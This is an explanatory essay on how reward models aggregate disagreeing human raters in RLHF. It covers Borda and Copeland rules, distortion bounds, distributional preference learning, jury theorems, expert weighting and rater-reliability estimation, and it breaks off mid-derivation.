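Suppose raters compare three answers to a question: a fluent but wrong one (F), a correct one (C), and a weak one (W). Lay raters make up 60% of the pool and rank them F, C, W. The other 40% are experts, who rank them C, W, F.

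| Answer | Preferred to F | Preferred to C | Preferred to W | Borda score | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F (fluent, wrong) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| C (correct) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| W (weak) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Raters prefer F to both C and W by 60 to 40, yet C gets the highest reward. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters would choose C over F and 82% would choose C over W. The actual shares are 40% and 100%. Both pairs of figures average 70%, so the fit is as good as it can be.

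C ranks first because nobody ranks it last. Everyone prefers it to W, while 40% of raters prefer even W to F. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure, in which three people out of five rank blue first but the Borda rule picks red. The paper presents this as a counterintuitive failure to reflect what the group wants. In the example above, the same feature of the rule puts the correct answer first.

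C scores higher than F because experts make up 40% of the raters, not because they know more. If that 40% were instead people who disliked F's tone and ranked the answers the same way, the labels and rewards would be identical. With experts at 30% of the pool, F would score 0.70 and C 0.65, and the reward model would favour the wrong answer. Experts must make up more than one third of the pool for C to score higher. A developer could give experts' labels more weight, but would first need a way to tell competent raters from raters who merely disagree.

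The outcome also depends on W, which no one wants the model to produce. If developers leave W out, only F and C are compared, and F wins by 0.41. C wins only if W makes up more than a fifth of the outputs that developers sample for comparison. Adding three rewordings of F that raters considered equal to the original would cut W's share to a sixth, and F would win even though no rater's preferences had changed.

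Such near-duplicates are common because a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours. The developer must decide which outputs count as close, and two sentences that differ only in "daily" and "weekly" look very similar.

Better models may also produce fewer answers like W. In this example, that would remove the comparisons that kept C ahead. The experts' objection to F would still be in the data, but only as 40% of the votes in a comparison that F wins.

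The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If just over a third of the lay raters chose W whenever they saw it beside C, C's score would drop below 0.6 and F would win. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to try this, but users who know that their feedback shapes a product they rely on might.

### Small gaps and safe answers

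Optimisation can magnify these modest differences in reward, just as it can magnify a modest lay majority for the daily dose of methotrexate. With the drift penalty $\beta$ at 0.05, C's lead of 0.31 multiplies its odds against F by about 450 at the optimum. Without W in the comparisons, F leads by 0.41, which multiplies its odds against C by about 3,300. If the starting model produced F and C equally often, including or omitting the weak answer W would determine whether the trained model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

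Borda scores favour outputs that most people find acceptable over outputs that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason, alongside deliberate safety training, that chatbots can feel like "the safe average". This is a mathematical prediction, not a measurement. It fits the complaints about stock phrases from the writers who judged machine fiction, since a general audience rarely marks an answer down much for a familiar phrase.

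### Taking the majority vote first

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's labels as noise. This is reasonable if the majority is usually right, but it also changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model fitted to majority verdicts follows the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. F wins two, C wins one and W wins none, so discarding the minority's labels switches the result from the correct answer to the wrong one.

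Keeping only the majority label also discards the margin, so a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split become the same label and the experts' dissent is lost. Because every comparison is then recorded as unanimous, the best-fitting gaps between scores grow without limit unless the developer penalises large scores.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) described reward-model training in general as akin to finding Copeland winners. By the Borda theorem, that description fits only when the labels are majority verdicts. Many projects collect just one label per pair, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities in that case. But the majority on each pair is then a single person, so the result gives little assurance that the model will follow a wider public.

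The Borda and Copeland results both assume that a reward model can score each output separately. Real reward models use the same parameters to score everything, which lets them judge outputs no rater has seen but also means that changing one score can change others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a linear reward model, which adds up fixed features of an output with learned weights, can score W above C even if every rater prefers C to W. The fit has to find one set of weights for all comparisons, and it may get a unanimous pair wrong to better match more numerous or more influential ones.

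Fitting to majority preferences does not solve this. The same paper proves that any linear rule that uses only majority preferences will sometimes contradict a preference that all raters share. The linear case is a simplification, because most reward models also learn their features. However, Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in richer models.

### Raters who care more

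Raters can also differ in how much an answer matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Their labels count the same as those from low-income students, even though their preference is mild and the low-income students need the information. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms a few.

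If raters gave numerical scores on a common scale, developers could average them, and strong preferences would carry more weight. Comparisons do not allow this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method of learning from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, will rank outputs by average benefit incorrectly for some population. They also show that Bradley-Terry training puts outputs in the right order if the differences between raters follow the same distribution for every output, independently of one another. The condition fails for advice about Pell Grants, which raters differ about far more than most other advice, and for errors that only experts notice.

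Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much a developer can lose this way. They suppose that each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each output, and compare the average utility of the trained model with the best that was possible:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

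The best possible distortion is 1. At a distortion of 2, users in the least favourable population get half the benefit they could have had.

In this model, a user prefers output $x$ to output $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x) - u(y)))$, where $u$ is that user's utility and $\eta$ sets how closely choices follow it. Gölz and colleagues write $\eta$ as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the drift penalty. At $\eta = 5$, a user who gets full benefit from one output and none from the other picks the better one 99% of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, they pick it 62% of the time.

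Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\eta = 5$ and close to $\eta/2$ for larger values. To see why, suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from output A and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. When raters compare A with another output, nearly all of the first group choose A, along with 38% of the second group, who barely mind either way. That adds up to almost exactly half. Contests among the other outputs are also even, because nobody has a preference. Every comparison therefore looks like a coin toss and no method can pick out A, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

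The guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent, because their inconsistency is evidence of how strong their preferences are. People sometimes choose against a weak preference but hardly ever against a strong one. If everyone always picked the output they liked better, however slightly, the labels would not show how strong their preferences were.

Asking each rater for more than one comparison could help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough, under some assumptions, to reveal how preferences vary across the population. The rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT contain more than two comparisons per rater, but the usual loss doesn't use the fact that the pairs in a ranking came from one person.

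### How much does ordinary training lose?

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a model whose outputs no rival model can beat on average, without using scores. If most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, the resulting model produces each of the three some of the time.

| Method | Worst-case distortion, model free to move | Worst-case distortion, model kept near its starting point |
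| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about $\eta/2$ | At least about $\eta/2$ |
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF | About $\eta$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |

Gölz and colleagues showed only that RLHF's figure in the middle column lies between roughly $\eta$ and a multiple of $\eta^2$. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) closed most of the gap by proving that the Borda rule's distortion is at most twice the unavoidable minimum. It proved the same guarantee for the Copeland rule, so taking majority votes first does not worsen the worst case on this measure.

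The exponential figure is alarming because developers do keep models near their starting point in practice. It comes from a contrived case with three outputs. Nearly all users love the third output, but the starting model almost never produces it, so training can only shift probability between the first two. Most users get a little value from the first and none from the second, which a tiny minority loves.

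Nearly all the labels, however, compare one of these two outputs with the popular third. Both usually lose, but the minority who strongly like the second give it a few more wins, so the reward model scores it higher than the first. Training then moves the model to an output that is worthless to almost everyone. As with F, C and W, the ranking of two outputs depended on comparisons with a third.

Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 reply with Oko, Ulichney and others, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They conclude in the subtitle that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the outputs that raters compared and those that the starting model tends to produce. When the two match, RLHF's distortion is of order $\eta$, the same order as the unavoidable minimum. When they differ, the loss in a representative case grows roughly as $\eta B$,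 where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the mismatch. If one output were a thousand times more common among the comparisons than in the starting model, $B$ would have to be about 7.

The favourable bound addresses the worst of the earlier result, but only under some conditions. Oko and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards before using them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, add that the bound matches the best possible figure only up to a constant factor, and that it assumes unlimited comparisons, with both outputs in each pair drawn independently from the starting model. A developer who collects fresh labels on the current model's outputs is closer to these conditions than one who reuses labels from an older model.

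Sampling also affects public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks the models with the same Bradley-Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, and that the ranking depends heavily on which models the site pairs. The site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

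Low distortion also doesn't ensure correct answers. F wins both of its majority contests, so Nash learning, which has the best possible distortion guarantee, would produce F every time, while ordinary RLHF, with a guarantee half as good, would produce C. The framework infers benefit from choices. That may be a fair way to treat taste in prose, but when a lay rater trusts an answer that gives the wrong methotrexate dose, the framework counts that answer as beneficial to the rater.

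Average welfare can rise while particular groups lose. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, whom they grouped by age, coffee expertise and other traits. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained on those comparisons, and measured welfare with other people's ratings. Nash learning raised welfare for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. For the group that fared worst, the best fixed mix of coffees would have given 28% more welfare than Nash learning did. Serving the four coffees at random would have cut that gap to 12%, and their own method, which serves different mixes to different groups, cut it to 8%.

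*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a general reason for such results. Pooled training settles where giving each source of labels slightly more weight would, on average, leave total welfare unchanged, although more weight for an individual source could still raise or lower it.

Giving each group its own answer works well for matters of taste such as coffee. It would also suit fiction, where a chatbot could write plainly for one reader and strangely for another. It doesn't help with questions of fact, because a patient and a pharmacist who ask about the dose of a drug need the same answer.

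### Keeping the spread of verdicts

A single score doesn't show whether raters agreed. An output that every rater finds mediocre can get the same reward as one that half the raters admire and half consider dangerous. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model assigns probabilities to a range of possible scores for each output.

They built two versions. One describes the scores by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a measure of spread, and no longer the logistic function). For each label in which a rater preferred output $a$ to output $b$, training minimises

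$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If raters split evenly over outputs whose means differ, the model can account for the split by widening the spread. The other version, called categorical, divides the scale into steps and learns a probability for each, so it can represent a pool with two opposed camps. In both, the spread stands for disagreement or shifting criteria among raters. More data would not necessarily shrink it.

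The categorical version can reproduce the labels on F, C and W exactly. It puts F at the top of the scale with probability 0.6 and at the bottom with probability 0.4, and C and W in between, with C above W. A developer can then train cautiously by scoring each output near the low end of its range. This ranks C first, W second and F last, as the experts do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on the labels that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. In about half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the rest the more harmless one. The researchers mixed the two halves without telling the reward model which was which. To see whether it would notice, they calculated

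$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs. In the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both had detected that the pool contained more than one standard.

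The next test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful one, and the researchers counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also checked how often the model agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. "Cautious" scoring used the 1st percentile of each answer's range of scores.

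| Reward model | Labels | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

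Cautious scoring with the categorical version roughly halved the standard model's jailbreak failures but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. The improvement came entirely from the caution, since both new versions did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one when the researchers used the average of the range instead. The researchers tested only the reward models, so the experiment does not show how a chatbot trained on those models' scores would behave.

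When a pool includes both lay raters and experts, judging an answer by the low end of its range has the advantage that a small group can block a bad answer. If pharmacists made up 5% of the raters, they could sharply lower the low end of a dangerous answer's range, whereas their votes would have little effect under the Borda rule. But any group of that size could do the same. A correct answer that 5% of raters find offensive or refuse to believe would also be marked down, because the spread shows that raters disagree but not which of them is right.

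Distributional learning also needs at least one group of raters to notice the problem. If the whole pool accepts a wrong dose, the answer will get a high score with a narrow spread.

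## When is a majority of ordinary raters more accurate than an expert?

When raters disagree about an answer, a developer has to work out which side is right. For a question with a correct answer, such as how often a patient should take methotrexate, counting votes may be a good way to find that answer. Mathematicians have studied when this works since the eighteenth century, and several experiments have compared crowds of lay raters with experts. Whether a majority has a right to decide, even when it is wrong, is a separate question.

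### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the founding result in 1785. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance $p$ of being right. The votes are also independent, so knowing that one voter was right does not change the chance that another was. For an odd number of voters $n$, the chance that the majority is right is

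$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each rater's chance $p$ of being right is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of raters $n$ and approaches 1. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the right answer, and with more tosses it becomes less likely that most of them come out wrong.

Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time. A majority of 11 such raters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A majority of about 40 matches an expert who is right 90% of the time.

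When raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each of 101 independent raters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and a developer would do far better to ask one rater at random. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Small differences in individual accuracy around 50% therefore make a large difference to the accuracy of a large crowd.

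Forty lay raters may also cost more than the expert they replace. In the translation study by Popov and colleagues, expert judgements cost about seven and a half times as much as lay ones. At that ratio, forty lay raters would cost over five times as much as one expert. But if each lay rater were right 75% of the time, five would be enough to match the expert and would cost less.

The theorem extends to questions with more than two possible answers, where raters need not be right more than half the time. If raters vote independently and each is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, the most popular answer in a large enough group will be correct.

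### Weighting unequal raters

Condorcet assumed that voters are equally competent. When they aren't, giving everyone one vote can waste an expert's knowledge. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two lay raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the lay raters.

It is better still to count everyone but give the expert's vote more weight. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that if votes are independent and both answers are equally likely at the outset, the most accurate rule gives each voter a weight proportional to

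$$w = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

They also point to a paper by Nitzan and Paroush, *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982).

The rule follows from how independent evidence combines. A vote from a rater who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A vote from a 90% expert multiplies them by 9. Five lay raters who agree multiply the odds by about 7.6, so it takes a sixth, who raises the figure to about 11.4, to overrule the expert. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the developer can add weights (2.20 for the expert and 0.41 for each lay rater, using natural logarithms). If lay raters are divided, only the margin between the two sides counts. An expert facing 101 independent lay raters would seldom change the result, because the margin among them would average about twenty votes.

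A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the developer should count their vote as one for the opposite answer.

Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Following one of the best members gives 90% accuracy, and a simple majority vote gives 87.7%. Suitably weighted votes give 92.7%, because the two best members decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when those two disagree.

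To use these weights, a developer has to estimate each rater's accuracy. This is fairly easy if the raters have judged some items with gold labels, and much harder if nobody knows any of the answers.

### When raters share a mistake

Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. Raters who work alone can still make the same errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters usually share evidence, concepts and habits of thought. When these mislead one voter, they tend to mislead others too, so votes are usually positively correlated.

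A few lines of algebra show how much this matters. If the correctness of any two raters has correlation $\rho$, the share of correct votes among $n$ raters is as variable as it would be among

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.2, which sounds mild, 101 raters carry the information of about five. Hiring more would barely help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is exactly five.

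When people rate model outputs, an obvious source of such correlation is the output itself, since every rater reads the same text. If one answer is more fluent or sounds more confident, it attracts all of them, including those who would otherwise have been unsure about the facts. Many raters are then right together if that answer is correct, and wrong together if it isn't. The lay participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues trusted inaccurate medical answers about as much as doctors' answers, and they probably shared this kind of weakness.

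Suppose the better-sounding answer is correct on two thirds of questions, and each rater is right 75% of the time on those. On the remaining third, the better-sounding answer is wrong, and each rater is right only 30% of the time. Overall, each rater is right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's example. Raters' errors are independent within each kind of question, but across all the questions, whether one rater is right has a correlation of about 0.19 with whether another is.

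| Raters | Majority right, better-sounding answer correct | Majority right, better-sounding answer wrong | Majority right, all questions | For comparison: independent raters at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 16% | 65% | 68% |
| 11 | 97% | 8% | 67% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 67% | 98% |

The majority's accuracy stops improving at about 67%, the share of questions on which the better answer also looks better to most raters. On the rest, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 70 out of 100 lay raters prefer the answer that contains the daily methotrexate dose, a single rater has a 30% chance of rejecting it, but a majority of 101 would almost never do so. The developer would also see a margin of about 70 to 30, similar to the margin on questions that the crowd gets right.

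Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a more general version of this limit, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. Larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but only if voters' competence is at least as likely to be above one half by any given amount as below it by the same amount.

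Correlation also changes how much an expert's vote should count. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating voters whose choices are linked as a bloc and weighting each bloc by the accuracy of its joint verdict. In the example above, the whole lay crowd is one bloc that is right two thirds of the time, which gives it a weight of 0.69. An expert who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question has a weight of 2.20. The developer should therefore follow the expert over the majority of even a thousand lay raters, and would be right in 82% of such disagreements. If the raters were independent, a margin of six votes would be enough to overrule the same expert.

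Experts can share biases too, and when they do, the majority of a panel can be less accurate than a single expert. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) describes an experiment in which 20 art professionals judged whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. Most leaned towards the lower price, perhaps because they knew expensive works are rare. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging it to be worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only about 10% of the time.

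### How many lay raters equal an expert?

The best-known estimate of how many ordinary raters it takes to match one expert is about four. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. In one, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers then checked how closely the workers' average scores followed those of six experts.

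The averaged ratings of four workers correlated with the experts' ratings about as well as another expert's did. The number of workers needed varied by emotion: two for anger, disgust and sadness, seven for joy, and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers correlated slightly less well with the experts than a single expert did (0.69 against 0.71).

Lay raters did well on the other tasks too. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, the majority vote of ten raters matched the expert label 89.7% of the time, not far below the 91% and 96% agreement that earlier studies had found among experts. In another task, workers chose which sense of the word "president" a passage used. Their majority vote differed from the expert label in one of 177 examples, where the expert had wrongly marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company and the workers had voted nine to one against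 that label.

Snow and colleagues also weighted the votes using a version of the logarithmic rule, estimating each worker's accuracy from examples with known answers. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events.

The researchers then trained simple programs to recognise emotions in headlines. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one lay label per headline did better on average than a program trained on one expert's labels. They suggest that each expert had consistent quirks, which the program learned, whereas each set of lay labels came from several people whose quirks partly cancelled out. This is encouraging for developers who collect one label per comparison, because training a model on many raters' labels averages out some of the errors that raters do not share.

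These results probably overstate how well lay raters would judge chatbots. Snow and colleagues chose tasks they thought were natural for non-experts. Any fluent reader of English knows what a president is and what makes a headline sad, so individual accuracy is well above one half. Lay raters have no comparable knowledge to draw on when checking a drug dose.

Fact-checking is a harder test, because the answer is often outside the rater's knowledge. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) studied 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk saw only headlines and opening lines and spent about 36 seconds on each article.

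The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and all three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. When the lay raters could see who had published an article, the average rating of eight of them, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 lay raters, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher than 0.62.

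However, this comparison favours the crowd. An average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings, so anyone's ratings will tend to correlate better with it. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other would have had a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. By that measure, 22 lay raters nearly matched one fact-checker. This is still impressive, because ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

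Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could separate true articles from the rest. Given one article that most of the fact-checkers had rated true and one that they had not, a crowd of 26 scored the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and below 80% for the others. Adding more raters hardly improved accuracy. Errors shared among the raters could explain this, but the fact-checkers' disagreements also limit how well anyone can predict their verdicts.

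Restricting the crowd to people with more political knowledge, or to those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, did not make a crowd of 26 significantly more accurate, but it roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Condorcet's arithmetic predicts this when most errors are scattered, because a large enough crowd cancels them out, and fewer raters are needed when they are knowledgeable.

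*Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, a paper on COVID-19 misinformation, cites earlier experiments in which workers' combined ratings of political statements also agreed with expert labels. Letting lay raters do their own research may not make them more accurate, since *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that searching the web can make people more likely to believe false stories. Allen and colleagues add that their crowd was split between two political camps of similar size. Where one group greatly outnumbers another, falsehoods about the smaller group could be rated true on average.

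Ordinary raters can match or beat experts when the experts are not very accurate themselves. The Stockholm School of Economics describes a study in which people predicted whether claims from early COVID-19 research papers would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Beginners did as well as experienced participants, or slightly better, but the experienced participants were right only about 57% of the time. A developer who pays for experts needs some evidence that they are accurate at the particular task, and a degree or a job title may not be enough.

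### Recovering a correct minority answer

If a few people in a crowd know the answer and most are misled in the same way, a majority vote selects the wrong answer. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to recover what the few know in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They ask each person which answer is correct and what share of the others will choose each answer. They then select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

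One of their examples is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also tend to realise that most others will get it wrong, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. As a result, the group overestimates the "yes" vote. According to RetailWire, about a third of a group of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology correctly said no, but the group had predicted that only 23% would, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

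Weighting votes by confidence would not have made the minority's answer win in this case, because people on both sides were about equally sure. McCoy proves the stronger point that no method using only votes and confidence can always be right, by constructing two questions with identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers.

The reason predictions help is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. Everyone knows these two figures and starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, but nobody knows which case is real. Each person treats their own view as a piece of evidence. Someone who leans towards yes now puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at $0.9/(0.9+0.6)$, or 60%, and so predicts a "yes" vote of

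$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 78\%$$

By the same reasoning, someone who leans towards no predicts that 66% will say yes. If Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of the group says yes while the average prediction is about 73%, so "no" does better than expected. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes against an average prediction of about 77%, so "yes" would do better than expected. The method picks the correct answer in both cases, even though most people say yes each time. It works because every prediction is a weighted average of the two possible vote shares, so it falls between them.

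McCoy reports tests of the method on 490 questions about American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall and 48% fewer on state capitals. The reduction was only 14% on general knowledge, apparently because most of the average predictions were close to 50–50 and so gave the method little information. Dermatologists judged the skin lesions and some of those judging the artworks were professionals, so the method is useful for panels of experts as well as lay crowds.

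The surprisingly popular method has had more mixed results in forecasting. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* found that the method predicted the winners of 256 American football games better than majority voting, media experts or a statistical rating system, though the researchers called their results exploratory. In later forecasts of sports results and the 2018 US midterm elections, its advantage was slight even among people with proven expertise. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022), in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, also use people's predictions about others to draw on the experts within a group.

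The method works only if somebody in the group has the relevant knowledge, people have a reasonable idea of how others would vote in each case, and the experts realise that they are in the minority. Suppose 70% of a mixed pool says that patients take methotrexate daily and expects 90% of the pool to agree. If the 30% who know that it is weekly expect 60% to say "daily", the average prediction for "daily" is 81%. The actual figure of 70% is lower, so the method correctly selects "weekly". But if the 30% assume that nearly everyone else knows the answer too, and expect only 10% to say "daily", the average prediction drops to 66%. The actual figure is then higher than predicted, so the method wrongly selects "daily".

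A small group with a confident false belief can also make the method fail. McCoy imagines a secret sect whose members believe that the world will end tomorrow. If outsiders underestimate how many people believe this, the sect's answer becomes surprisingly popular. People who want a particular answer to win could also make it surprisingly popular on purpose by predicting little support for it, although McCoy describes a payment scheme meant to discourage this.

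An ordinary preference label doesn't include a prediction of how other raters will respond, so a developer would have to collect one separately. None of McCoy's tests involved long passages of machine-written text, and raters may find it harder to predict how others will judge a whole answer than how they will respond to a one-line question about a state capital.

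## Can training tell an incompetent rater from a dissenting one?

Weighting raters by accuracy is easy when a developer knows how accurate each one is, but most developers have only the labels and a record of who gave them. Several methods use that record to estimate each rater's reliability while fitting the reward model, so that careless raters count for less. These methods work well in simulations, where researchers decide in advance which raters are careless. Real labels are harder to interpret because a pharmacist who disagrees with nine lay raters about methotrexate leaves the same record as a careless rater who disagrees with nine careful ones, or as someone who wants a different sort of answer.

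### A competence parameter for each rater

The Bradley-Terry model treats all raters alike. The simplest way to let them differ is to multiply the difference in scores by a number $\beta_i$ for each rater $i$:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)$$

A rater with a large $\beta$ nearly always picks the output with the higher score, a rater with a $\beta$ near zero guesses, and a rater with a negative $\beta$ tends to pick the output with the lower score. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty.

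Suppose output A is better than output B by 1, and two raters have a $\beta$ of 2 and 0.5. The first picks A 88% of the time and the second 62%. If a developer pools equal numbers of their labels, A wins 75% of the time, and ordinary fitting gives a difference of about 1.11. The first rater's labels would give 2 and the second's 0.5 if each set were fitted separately. The pooled estimate is close to the true difference only by luck. If A were better by 3, the pooled estimate would be 2.28, because the stronger rater already picks A almost every time and has little room to pick it more often.

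Pooling can also get the order wrong when raters judge different pairs. Say the stronger rater compares A with B, where A is truly better by 1, and the weaker rater compares C with B, where C is truly better by 3. Ordinary fitting puts A ahead of B by 2 and C ahead of B by 1.5, so it ranks A above C, although C is better by 2.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The standard method for estimating reliability comes from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) dealt with errors in patient records, where nobody had access to the patient's "true" response. The manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes the set-up as several raters each sorting items into categories, such as doctors classifying patients.

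Each rater gets a table of error rates, which holds the chance that they answer $k$ when the truth is $c$. Such a table can describe a rater who catches every dangerous dose but also flags half of the safe ones, which a single accuracy figure cannot. The method then alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters:

1. Guess the answer to each question, for instance from each answer's share of the votes.
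2. Treat these guesses as the truth and estimate each rater's error rates, along with how common each answer is.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The EM algorithm is named after its expectation and maximisation steps. The documentation of Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, labels step 3 the E-step and step 2 the M-step. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure".

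For example, suppose a round starts with estimates that rater A is right 90% of the time and raters B and C are each right 60% of the time. A answers "weekly" and the other two answer "daily". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds on "weekly" are $9/(1.5 \times 1.5) = 4$, a probability of 80%. The next round counts this as 0.8 of a correct answer for A and 0.2 each for B and C.

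It may seem odd that labels can reveal who is accurate when nobody knows the answers. The information comes from how often raters agree. Take questions with two equally likely answers and raters who make independent mistakes. If $g_{ij}$ is how often raters $i$ and $j$ agree and $p_i$ is how often rater $i$ is right, then $2g_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$. With three raters, this can be solved for each one:

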